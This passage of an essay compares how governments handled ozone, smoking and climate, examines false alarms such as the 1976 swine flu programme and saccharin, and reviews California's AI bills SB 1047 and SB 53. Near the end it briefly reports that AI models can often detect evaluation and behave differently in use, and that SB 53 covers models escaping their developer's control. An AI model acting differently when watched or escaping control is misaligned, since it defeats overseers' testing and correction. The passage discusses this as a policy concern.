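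Scientific consensus could still help governments act, even though ozone shows that it is unnecessary and smoking shows, even more clearly than climate, that it is not enough. A better test is whether policy on a single problem changed when the evidence did. As predictions of ozone loss fell in the early 1980s, American plans for wider limits on CFCs lapsed. Nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported in March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and within about two years of the report governments had replaced a 50% cut with a phase-out. A new administration contributed to the earlier change and better substitutes to the later one, but evidence probably influenced both. On climate, by contrast, emissions grew fastest while experts were becoming more certain. Stronger agreement seems to help most when governments can afford the next step.

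A shared assessment also need not be conclusive. The 1986 report did not settle what caused the ozone hole, but it gave negotiators one set of predictions to argue about instead of six. Grundmann's cases are evidence against waiting for certainty, but governments can still ask scientists for a joint statement of what they do and do not know.

Grundmann also argues, more boldly, that the pursuit of consensus held climate policy back. Rowland had campaigned openly for a CFC ban, whereas most climate scientists kept to the IPCC's cautious wording, so committed opponents of regulation faced no equally committed advocates in the American media. As evidence, Grundmann counted news stories around the main climate conferences. In the month around the Kyoto meeting, German outlets in his database averaged about nine stories each and American outlets about four. But the database held 28 German outlets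 and 438 American ones, so the averages compare very different sorts of publication. When he compared one leading newspaper per country, the counts were similar, with 53 stories on the greenhouse effect in the *New York Times*, 50 in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* and 55 in the *Financial Times*. The US Senate had also already voted against a Kyoto-style treaty five months before the meeting. Grundmann calls his lesson speculative, which seems right.

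His point about leading countries has better support. American embassies and scientists lobbied other governments for ozone controls. American environmentalists were so effective in Britain that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them. Nobody put comparable pressure on the United States over climate.

### What the treaties would cost the United States, and bring it

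In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2007) argues that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol mainly because of how Americans saw the costs and benefits to their own country. His Montreal figures come from the EPA, as reported in a book by the economist Scott Barrett. His Kyoto figures come from a 2000 book by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

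| For the United States | Montreal (billions of 1985 dollars) | Kyoto (billions of 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits if all parties comply | 3,575 | 12 |
| Benefits if it acts alone | 1,373 | About 0 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 |

On these estimates, the United States would gain about $170 for every dollar it spent on the Montreal Protocol, and would spend $27 for every dollar it gained from Kyoto. Cutting CFCs was worthwhile even if no other country did so, so ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate even though all would gain if everyone cooperated.

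In the break-even rule, most of the difference comes from e, the share of the loss that a treaty would prevent. Nordhaus and Boyer put the worldwide cost of climate change at about $4 trillion and the worldwide benefit of Kyoto at $96 billion, so the treaty would have prevented about 2.4% of the loss. They expected it to reduce warming by just 0.03°C by 2100, because it set mild limits and only for industrialised countries. The EPA expected the world to lose half its ozone by 2100 without controls and 1.2% with the Montreal Protocol, which means the protocol would prevent about 98% of the loss. The lowest worldwide cost that Sunstein gives for Kyoto is $217 billion, more than twice the benefit. On these figures, Kyoto would have failed the break-even test even if everyone had been certain that people were warming the planet.

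The two sets of estimates are not strictly comparable, however. The EPA counted skin cancer deaths up to 2165 and used a low discount rate, the yearly rate at which economists reduce the value of future benefits. A benefit of $100 a century from now is worth about $14 today at a rate of 2%, but about $2 at 4%. Sunstein also gives a worldwide estimate for Montreal, based on a Canadian study that stopped at 2060. In that estimate, the benefits are about $1.1 trillion and the costs $235 billion. Those benefits are less than a third of what the EPA expected for the United States alone. The treaty still looks well worth its cost, but the ratio of benefits to costs is about five to one instead of 170 to one.

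The Kyoto figures are just as uncertain. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates of the American cost ran from $91 billion with worldwide trading of emission permits to $852 billion with no trading. Even the lowest figure is well above $12 billion. But Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, expected the treaty's total benefits to exceed its costs if countries made the cuts where they were cheapest. The British government's 2006 Stern Review also put the damage from climate change at 5 to 20% of world output, far above Nordhaus and Boyer's estimate.

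Daniel Magraw, an American official for most of the 1990s, doubts that such calculations drove policy at all. In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008), he objects that nobody can sensibly put a price on possibilities such as a shift in ocean currents. He adds that Kyoto was meant as a first step, because developing countries had refused to accept limits until rich countries showed that they would cut their own emissions. An estimate for Kyoto alone therefore omits any later treaties it might have made possible. He blames America's rejection of Kyoto on a Congress hostile to regulation, an administration close to the oil industry and a Senate that would not approve even the Law of the Sea Convention, which presidents of both parties, industry and environmentalists all supported.

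Nordhaus and Boyer's book appeared three years after the Senate's vote, so their figures cannot have persuaded the senators. Sunstein claims only that senators had a rough sense that the treaty would cost a lot and achieve little. There is better evidence that economic analysis directly influenced ozone policy. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls. Benedick recalled that the study was "a major break" in the Reagan administration's internal dispute.

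Europe's record is stronger evidence than these totals that cost matters. Britain resisted ozone controls while its largest chemical company, ICI, was exporting CFCs. It later became a leader on climate, when climate targets cost it little. When Britain accepted an 8% cut in 1997, its emissions were already 5% below their 1990 level. Germany accepted the same cut when its emissions were already down by 10%, and Russia promised not to exceed a level that its emissions were already 30% below. A general difference in concern for the environment cannot easily explain why Britain resisted action on ozone and then led on climate, while the United States did the opposite.

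Ozone depletion and climate change also threatened different people. Skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people, many of whom lived in the countries that made and used most CFCs. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that 2.5°C of warming would cost India 4.9% of its income, but would cost the two largest emitters, the United States and China, only 0.45% and 0.22%. Orszag and Dinan (2008), economists at the Congressional Budget Office, point out that a worldwide scheme based on financial incentives would make emissions cuts cheaper but do much less to change who benefits from them.

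National gains do not explain why governments were slow to act on smoking, because those gains favoured early action. Smoking killed millions of Americans, and a country that reduces it keeps nearly all the benefit, even if other countries do nothing. But the burden of action fell on a few organised companies, on tobacco-growing districts with senior members in Congress, and on smokers themselves, while the people who would have lived longer did not know that they would benefit. Such burdens seem to delay action most when they fall on people who can block it, whatever the total for the nation.

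### Did substitutes make regulation possible?

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argues in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that alternatives to CFCs made regulation politically easy. DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement for its Freon refrigerants in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, seven years before the Montreal Protocol. Around the time the treaty was signed, the company applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives, and in 1988 the head of its Freon division spoke of "a billion-pound market". An earlier version of the essay, Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, suggests that climate policy should likewise put technology first, instead of using disputes about science to win regulations that force companies to innovate.

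DuPont's research into alternatives rose and fell with the prospect of regulation, though. The company identified HFC-134a two years after the *Nature* paper, in the same year that American agencies proposed phasing out CFC sprays. It cut back its research when the threat of further rules receded. Few customers would have paid more for HFC-134a while they could still buy CFCs. Grundmann therefore argues that alternatives reached the market only after governments had forced producers to give up CFCs.

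Pielke seems right that industry knew early on what might replace CFCs as refrigerants, and Grundmann seems right that regulation turned that knowledge into a product. The later version of Pielke's essay largely accepts this. It quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who compared the problem to the chicken and the egg, because substitutes required regulation and many people thought regulation required the promise of substitutes. Spray cans support Pielke more clearly, because shops already sold pumps and butane sprays when the agencies acted.

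Climate policy has followed the same cycle more slowly. Germany's guaranteed prices for solar power helped to make panels cheap, which made later policies easier to adopt. Germany could hardly have waited for cheap panels before passing a law, because the law created buyers for them.

For decades, smokers had no good substitute for cigarettes. Low-tar cigarettes did not work as one, and nicotine gum did not reach American pharmacies until 1984. On a short flight, however, smokers did not need a substitute because they could wait until they landed.

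### Few producers, and a treaty worth joining

Five companies in four countries made most of the world's CFCs: DuPont and Allied Chemical in the United States, Hoechst in Germany, ICI in Britain and Atochem in France (Robert Falkner, cited by Grundmann). Governments had few producers to persuade, and DuPont's change of position prompted others to follow. No oil company has that much influence over the others. In May 1997 John Browne, the head of BP, said that the time to consider climate policy was before anyone had conclusive proof, but five months later Exxon's chief executive was still arguing for delay.

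However, the American cigarette industry was just as concentrated, which helped it resist regulation. The presidents of five companies could meet in 1953 and agree on a common position. Having few producers helps an industry act together, but whether it supports or resists regulation depends on which is more profitable. DuPont could sell its customers a more expensive replacement for CFCs, while Philip Morris had nothing comparable to offer smokers.

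Barrett's own explanation is about how treaties change what countries gain by joining. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty must persuade countries to join, make them comply and require deep cuts, all at once. It is easy to achieve one or two of these by giving up another. Nearly every country joined the 1992 climate convention and complied with it because it required no cuts. A treaty that binds only some countries also causes trade leakage, in which polluting industries grow in the countries outside it and emissions rise there.

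The Montreal Protocol dealt with these problems through payments to developing countries and restrictions on trade with non-members. Each new member reduced the market open to outsiders, so the pressure to join grew with the membership. Enforcing the restrictions also served members' own interests by protecting their firms from competitors that still used cheap CFCs. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, describes the threat to restrict trade as so credible that members never had to carry it out.

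He gives a trade dispute as another example of a threat that worked without being carried out. In 2002 the United States imposed steel tariffs that broke World Trade Organization rules. The European Union prepared tariffs on products including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

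The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable penalty. Canada's emissions in 2005 were 30% above its target, and its government stopped trying to meet the target. Montreal's trade rules would be difficult to copy for greenhouse gases, because almost every product takes energy to make. Two identical goods from the same country can have caused very different emissions if their makers bought electricity from different sources. Barrett therefore proposed separate agreements for individual gases and industries, starting with HFCs, which governments could add to the Montreal Protocol or control through a similar treaty. Seven years later, governments added HFCs to the Protocol through the Kigali Amendment. This supports his approach, but HFCs come from much the same industry as CFCs, and the approach would be far harder to apply to coal and oil.

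Barrett's account explains why nearly every country joined the ozone treaty and kept to it, but not why the United States banned CFC sprays nine years before the treaty, or why countries took so long to regulate cigarettes, which they could do without a treaty.

### Shields and holes

The Canadian sociologist Sheldon Ungar argues that people understood the ozone problem because it fitted images they already had. Dangerous rays getting through a damaged shield were familiar from *Star Wars* and *Star Trek*, and the harm was skin cancer, which anyone could imagine getting. Global warming, by contrast, meant a rise of two or three degrees over several decades, in places where the temperature often changes by more than that in a day. Ungar calls ozone loss a "hot crisis", meaning one that people expect to affect their own lives.

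Yet ozone was not a leading public worry even when the Montreal Protocol was new. In an American poll from December 1987 and January 1988, cited by Pielke, ozone loss ranked 14th of 28 environmental problems, below farm runoff and contaminated tap water, and fewer than half of respondents expressed serious concern. Climate change has also been described vividly. Grundmann notes that German newspapers and broadcasters commonly spoke of a "climate catastrophe", and that British newspapers routinely linked extreme weather to warming.

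The poll and Ungar's argument are compatible, because people can easily understand a danger without ranking it above others. They didn't need to be very worried to switch to a roll-on deodorant. But the image of a hole dates from the mid-1980s, so it played no part in the spray-can ban. Smoking also shows that a vivid danger alone may do little to speed regulation. Lung cancer is at least as easy to picture as a damaged shield, and most Americans believed by 1968 that smoking caused cancer, but Congress didn't give a federal agency general authority over cigarettes until four decades later.

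### Which explanations survive

In the table, a plus means a factor favoured fast action, a minus means it hindered fast action, and ± means its effect was mixed. The scores are rough judgements.

| Factor | Ozone | Smoking | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement on the cause | ± Came after the first rules | + By 1964 | + By about 2007 |
| National benefits against costs | + Worth acting alone | + Benefits stayed at home | − Poor for the US under Kyoto |
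| Substitutes | + Ready for sprays, likely for other uses | − Few before the 1980s | ± Expensive until the 2010s |
| Producers' interests | + Could profit from substitutes | − Depended on cigarettes | − Mostly depended on fossil fuels |
| Cooperation between countries | + Trade rules rewarded joining | + Hardly needed | − Needed, but weakly enforced |
| Public image of the harm | + Vivid | + Vivid | ± Vague in the US, stronger in Germany |
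| Addiction and household habit | + Easy to change | − Addictive daily habit | − Heating, driving and diet, without addiction |

Scientific agreement was stronger on smoking than on ozone, yet governments acted more slowly on smoking, so agreement cannot be the main explanation. Ozone differs from both other cases in substitutes, producers' interests and household habits, all of which affect how much the people who must change have to give up. Climate action also faces an obstacle that action on smoking does not, because each country pays for its own emissions cuts but shares the benefit with the rest of the world.

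Comparing decisions within each history supports the same conclusion, and is more reliable than comparing one history with another because fewer other factors differ. American agencies banned CFCs in hairspray but not in refrigerators, and Congress banned smoking on aeroplanes but left cigarettes on general sale. Both times the government acted first where people could change most easily, although the evidence of harm was no stronger there.

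Three cases cannot show how much each factor contributed, because there are more factors than cases and some factors are linked. DuPont's interests, for example, changed partly because it had substitutes to sell. Sunstein warns that his own comparison has "only two data points". The cases also influenced one another, since diplomats modelled the climate talks on the ozone talks. Much of the evidence comes from the United States, which led on ozone and held back on climate, so the factors might differ in importance in a history centred on another country. All three hazards turned out to be real, so these cases cannot show how often governments respond to false alarms when they act early because acting is cheap.

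## Precautions that proved mistaken or costly

Histories that concentrate on real hazards can make early action look more successful than it is. Suppose governments act early on 100 warnings, of which 20 concern real hazards. Historians write about half of the real hazards but only 5% of the false alarms, because lapsed bans on harmless products are less interesting to write about. Readers then find 10 precautions that proved right and 4 that proved wrong, and conclude that early action is justified 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. If historians wrote only about real hazards, every precaution in their histories would look justified, whether the true figure was 20% or 80%.

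A 20% success rate might still be acceptable, because under the break-even rule, inexpensive precautions against large losses are worth taking even if most prove unnecessary. But a government that acts on many warnings needs some idea of how often they are false.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

For the European Environment Agency's first volume of *Late lessons* (2001), the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary. They received none they considered suitable, so the volume covered only missed hazards.

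For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 precautions that somebody had called a false alarm. They accepted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 to 95%) that the risk was absent. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions. To judge the evidence, they used reviews by international bodies first, then national reviews, then journal articles.

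The 2013 update, by Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, lists how they classified every case.

| Category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence supports the warning | Ozone loss |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Regulators took no action | MMR vaccine and autism |
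| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics considered only one of several dangers | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Regulators acted and the risk was absent | Saccharin |

Besides saccharin, the false alarms were the 1976 swine flu programme, restrictions on irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize against a crop disease that did much less damage than expected. Most arguments about precaution concern restrictions on products, and only the saccharin and food irradiation cases involved these.

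Hansen and Tickner's study cannot support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between". They upheld four of 88 complaints about false alarms, but that is not the share of precautions that failed. Estimating that share would require a list of precautions compiled without regard to how they turned out, and theirs came largely from critics of regulation. More than a quarter of the entries cite *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, a 1998 report from the American Council on Science and Health, a group that campaigns against health scares. Entries from other critics include global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Weak complaints like these lower the share that proves valid, regardless of how often regulators are wrong.

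The standard of proof also matters because harmlessness is very hard to establish. By 2013, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A harmless product can therefore remain in the "jury is still out" category for decades. If all 32 cases in that category proved harmless, and regulators had acted in each, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list.

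Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the study also labelled risks "real" on weak grounds. He argues that the researchers sometimes treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, or ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that others might classify some cases differently. Tickner was also an advocate of precaution and had co-edited the book that came out of the Wingspread meeting.

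Their definition leaves out two kinds of overreaction. One is a public scare without regulation. MMR vaccination rates fell in Britain after a small 1998 study suggested a link between the vaccine and autism, although health agencies kept recommending it. The other is a very strict rule against a real but small risk. People probably complain about such rules more often than about rules against risks that don't exist.

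A different list has a much higher share of false alarms. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, reports that 18 of 31 public warnings from 1948 to 1971 proved valid and 13 did not. An earlier researcher compiled the list by 1977, before later evidence settled many of the disputes, so hindsight had less influence on which cases it included. Mazur counted warnings whether or not governments acted on them, so his 42% share of false alarms is not a failure rate for precautions either. But it is closer to the false alarm rate a regulator faces when a warning arrives. He also found that warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from officials or campaigners. The amount of news coverage did not indicate whether a warning was true.

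The 88 cases do show that many favourite examples of excessive regulation are poor ones. They leave the frequency of false alarms unknown.

### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 a new strain of influenza appeared among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. About a dozen fell ill and one died, and blood tests suggested that the virus had infected several hundred. It resembled the virus that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. Few people under 50 had any protection against the new strain. But investigators found no human outbreak anywhere else.

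*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written for the US health secretary, reconstructs what happened next. In March the Center for Disease Control (CDC) consulted its vaccine advisers. Most seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not compare their figures. The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo presenting the choice as "go or no go". President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for the whole population.

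On 30 September, the day before vaccinations began, Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) published an economic study estimating that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. With a 10% chance of an epidemic, the expected loss was $600 million, so a $135 million programme had to prevent at least 22.5% of the loss to pay for itself. At 2%, the expected loss was $120 million, so even a perfect programme would have cost more than it saved. At 20%, preventing about 11% of the loss would have been enough. The programme could therefore have paid for itself under some of the experts' private estimates but not others, which is a good reason to have discussed them.

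The result also depended on how many people would accept the vaccine. Schoenbaum and colleagues concluded that offering it to everyone would not give the greatest net benefit, but that a programme for adults aged 25 and over would be justified if more than 59% of them accepted. About a fifth of Americans got the vaccine.

The government stopped the programme on 16 December, after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) reported 1,098 patients who fell ill between October and January, 532 of whom had recently been vaccinated. Some of those vaccinated would have developed the disorder anyway. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives a relative risk of 7.6 for the 1976 vaccine, and about ten extra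 cases per million vaccinations. With more than 40 million people vaccinated, that implies at least 400 extra cases. Between 3 and 10% of patients with the disorder die, so the vaccine may have killed from about a dozen to a few dozen people.

The epidemic never came. The vaccine was not the reason, because the virus did not reappear in other countries either. Hansen and Tickner estimate that the federal health department spent over $100 million directly, and state and local agencies $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits probably cost about another $100 million. These totals leave out lost trust. Mazur counts damage to regulators' credibility among the harms of a false alarm, because they need that credibility when the next warning arrives.

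Sencer, whom the next health secretary dismissed, later defended the decision with Millar, a colleague who had worked on the programme. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), they argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. The size of the possible losses supports their argument. The 1957 pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans, about 400 per million, compared with about ten extra cases of Guillain-Barré per million people vaccinated. In 1957, moreover, only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached patients before the main outbreaks.

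That is a good argument for making the vaccine, but a weaker one for vaccinating people before a second outbreak. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, asked what evidence would lead the CDC to stockpile the vaccine instead, and nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already dismissed stockpiling because immunity took two weeks to develop and air travel could spread the virus faster than clinics could respond.

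In the book's closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg reply that only manufacturing faced a tight deadline, because producers needed to order eggs to grow the vaccine. The government could have announced that vaccination would begin only after a second outbreak of a specified size. Leading sceptics told them that vaccinations could have been planned and carried out within two months of the virus's return. Waiting was risky, since two months might have been too slow for a fast pandemic. By October, however, nobody had found another outbreak for about eight months, and in a British experiment the virus had caused only minor symptoms in four of six volunteers.

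Ordering the vaccine in March therefore looks reasonable, but starting mass vaccination in October is much harder to defend. The World Health Organization had advised countries to "wait and see", and *WHO Knows Best* (Dehner, 2010) finds that this advice reflected limits on what its member states could produce. So although the advice looks wise in hindsight, it is not evidence that the organisation judged the risk better.

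### Saccharin

In March 1977 the FDA announced plans to ban saccharin, an artificial sweetener in use since the nineteenth century. In a Canadian experiment, rats fed a diet containing 5% saccharin had developed bladder tumours, particularly when their mothers had eaten it too. Critics pointed out that a person would have to drink about 800 cans of diet soda a day to get a comparable dose.

The FDA had little discretion, because a 1958 law known as the Delaney clause prohibited any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, regardless of its dose or benefits. The agency had already banned cyclamate, the main alternative, so a saccharin ban would have left people with diabetes without an approved calorie-free sweetener.

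Nobody could translate the rat results into a reliable estimate for people. In 1978 a National Academy of Sciences committee listed estimates from different methods, ranging from 0.001 to 5,200 lifetime cancers per million people exposed. The evidence from people was also mixed. In September 1977 a Canadian case-control study reported that men who used artificial sweeteners had 1.6 times the usual risk of bladder cancer, but found no increase among women.

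That November, after protests from consumers and the diet industry, Congress suspended the ban and required a label warning that saccharin caused cancer in laboratory animals. Cigarette packets at the time carried no warning about cancer, although the evidence against smoking was far stronger and came from studies of people.

Later research removed most of the concern that saccharin causes bladder cancer in people. A 1980 National Cancer Institute study of about 3,000 bladder cancer patients and 5,800 controls found no overall increase in risk among users of artificial sweeteners. Researchers also found that high doses of saccharin form particles in rats' urine that damage the bladder lining. Human urine has a different composition, so the same process is unlikely in people. The FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991, and Congress repealed the warning requirement in 2000.

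The false alarm probably did little harm, because saccharin stayed on sale and anyone who wanted it could ignore the label. Some people may have worried needlessly or gone back to sugar. Hansen and Tickner add that cheap saccharin had discouraged companies from developing other sweeteners, so doubts about it encouraged innovation. That is a real benefit, but restricting almost any dominant product would have the same effect, whether or not the product was harmful.

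A warning was reasonable in 1977. The ban would have been much harder to justify, because many people valued the product and the evidence could not show whether the risk was negligible or serious. The main mistake was keeping the warning for 20 years after the largest human study had found no overall effect.

### Closing nuclear plants

A precaution against a real hazard can also fail if people replace the restricted activity with something more dangerous. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 nuclear reactors within months and set dates for closing the rest. Japan stopped all its reactors while it revised its safety rules. Researchers have since tried to estimate the effects of losing this nuclear power.

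Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to model how Germany would have produced electricity if the reactors had kept running. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal plants ran more and polluted the air. They put the total cost at about $12 billion a year. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion, and deaths from air pollution still accounted for most of it.

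In Japan, imported fossil fuels replaced much of the nuclear power, and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that people used less electricity and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which had just over a quarter of Japan's population.

Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato calculated in 2019 that the two countries could have prevented about 28,000 deaths from air pollution and 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2011 and 2017 by cutting fossil fuels instead of nuclear power. This comparison is looser because it is based on what the countries could have done with the same effort, while the other two studies try to estimate what the closures caused.

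All these figures depend on assumptions about what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. German supporters of the phase-out argue that it was part of the same political bargain as the support for wind and solar power, and that keeping nuclear plants would have slowed renewables. Germany burned much less coal in 2023 than in 2011, but it could have burned less still, and Jarvis and his colleagues attribute extra coal use to the closures. The effect on carbon dioxide is less certain than the effect on air quality, because the European cap on emissions, which did not cover soot or other local pollutants, may have forced offsetting cuts in carbon dioxide elsewhere.

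The closures also removed some risk of a catastrophic accident. Spread over about ten reactors, the 2022 estimate comes to between €300 million and €800 million per reactor per year. If an accident cost €300 billion, its yearly chance would have to exceed one in 1,000 for closing a reactor to pay, even at the low end of that range. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only two accidents of their scale in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, a rate of one in 10,000. Opponents of nuclear power can reply that the worst possible accident has not happened yet, and that the calculation leaves out radioactive waste. Those omissions would need to be very large to reverse the result for plants already built.

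Cost played a larger part in decisions not to build nuclear plants. Hansen and Tickner point out that by late 1975 American utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished projects and cancelled nine others, mostly for financial reasons. This was before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, although critics often blame the long American pause in nuclear construction on fear after that accident.

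Regulators can sometimes reduce one risk without creating another. Nitrites in cured meat prevent botulism but can form carcinogens. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture ordered less nitrite in bacon and required an additive, such as a form of vitamin C, that blocks the reaction that forms carcinogens. Nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the carcinogens within a year after the department began inspecting plants. Banning nitrites would also have removed the protection against botulism.

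### Keeping a way back

These cases suggest that early action is easiest to reverse when a government can divide it into steps and delay the steps it cannot undo. For example, it can store a vaccine and delay the injections, which are irreversible. Fineberg later told WNYC Studios that producing the vaccine was a kind of insurance, and that the government had failed to separate it from the decision to immunise everyone.

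Germany and Japan both shut down nuclear reactors as a precaution. Germany closed its last three in April 2023, and operators have been dismantling the plants. Japan kept many of its reactors ready to restart and has brought more than a dozen back into service. Suspending them was still expensive, but Japan could reverse the decision.

Substitutes also limit the damage from a mistaken precaution. Hansen and Tickner note that the delay in approving food irradiation had little effect on consumers, because better hygiene could achieve much the same result.

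Even when a rule is reversible, someone has to reconsider it. After the swine flu programme, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended fixed points for re-evaluating decisions made on very limited data. The Montreal Protocol later included such reviews. Neustadt and Fineberg thought dates alone were not enough, because officials had reconsidered the vaccination programme several times without stating what would change their minds. They wanted agencies to publish their assumptions at the start, along with the evidence that would lead them to change course.

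Politics can make even a well-designed review ineffective. Sencer and Millar observe that turning a programme into a presidential initiative makes it harder to modify or stop. The saccharin label would have been easy to remove, but the law that required it had no expiry date, so it stayed until Congress repealed the law.

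## How much evidence AI law should require

People on opposite sides of the argument about AI law cite the same histories of tobacco, oil and climate treaties. California was the first place where their dispute shaped a major law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis, and signed a milder one a year later.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

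The first bill, SB 1047, applied mainly to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Its text is in the AGORA database of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Before training such a model, developers would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure they could shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, they would have had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, and outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

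*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter to Newsom from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties. At the time, no AI model had done harm on that scale.

Newsom's (2024) main objections in *SB 1047 Veto Message* were that a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger, since a small specialised model might do as much harm as a large one, and that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". But he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he was not asking for proof of harm. He did not say what lesser evidence would be enough.

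The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, replied in a California State Senate press release that AI companies themselves acknowledged the risks were "real and rapidly increasing". He rejected any suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis.

### Evidence before the harm

Newsom asked three scholars to lead an expert group on AI policy. In the group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that evidence includes more than observed harm, because nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. They wanted policymakers to use simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a model misbehave.

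By that standard, the evidence had grown since the veto. OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and its o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists.

The group treated tobacco and oil as warnings of what can happen when companies know more about a danger than the public does. It recommended that AI developers disclose more about their safety practices and that outsiders check those disclosures. It also cautioned that AI companies might have different motives from tobacco and oil companies, since many had called for transparency and published safety policies.

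The two histories support the case for disclosure better than the case for acting on predictions. Bommasani and colleagues call the oil companies' early internal evidence conclusive, although outside scientists with similar projections did not agree on the cause of warming until the 2000s. None of the group's six historical cases is a false alarm, so they cannot show the consequences of acting on a prediction that turns out to be wrong.

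The American ban on CFC sprays is a closer precedent for acting on a theoretical model, but the chemistry behind it was easier to test than AI is. Chemists could measure each reaction in a laboratory. AI models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so a reassuring test result may not show how they will behave in use.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The table compares it with the vetoed bill, using the texts of both bills and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

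| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Before training | Safety protocol, cybersecurity and a way to shut the model down | No requirements |
| Release | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Legal once the developer publishes a transparency report |
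| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Largest penalties | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

According to AGORA's text of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models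 they use internally, normally every three months. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

SB 53 doesn't specify how safe a model has to be. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It took half a century and a trial about intent to get a racketeering judgment against the cigarette companies for statements about their products.

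SB 53 kept the computing threshold that Newsom had criticised a year earlier, so the threshold was probably not his decisive objection. The evidence of danger had grown in the meantime, but that would have been a reason to sign a stricter bill. More likely, he signed SB 53 because its requirements for companies were much lighter. In the older cases, too, governments acted first where action cost least.

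### The evidence dilemma

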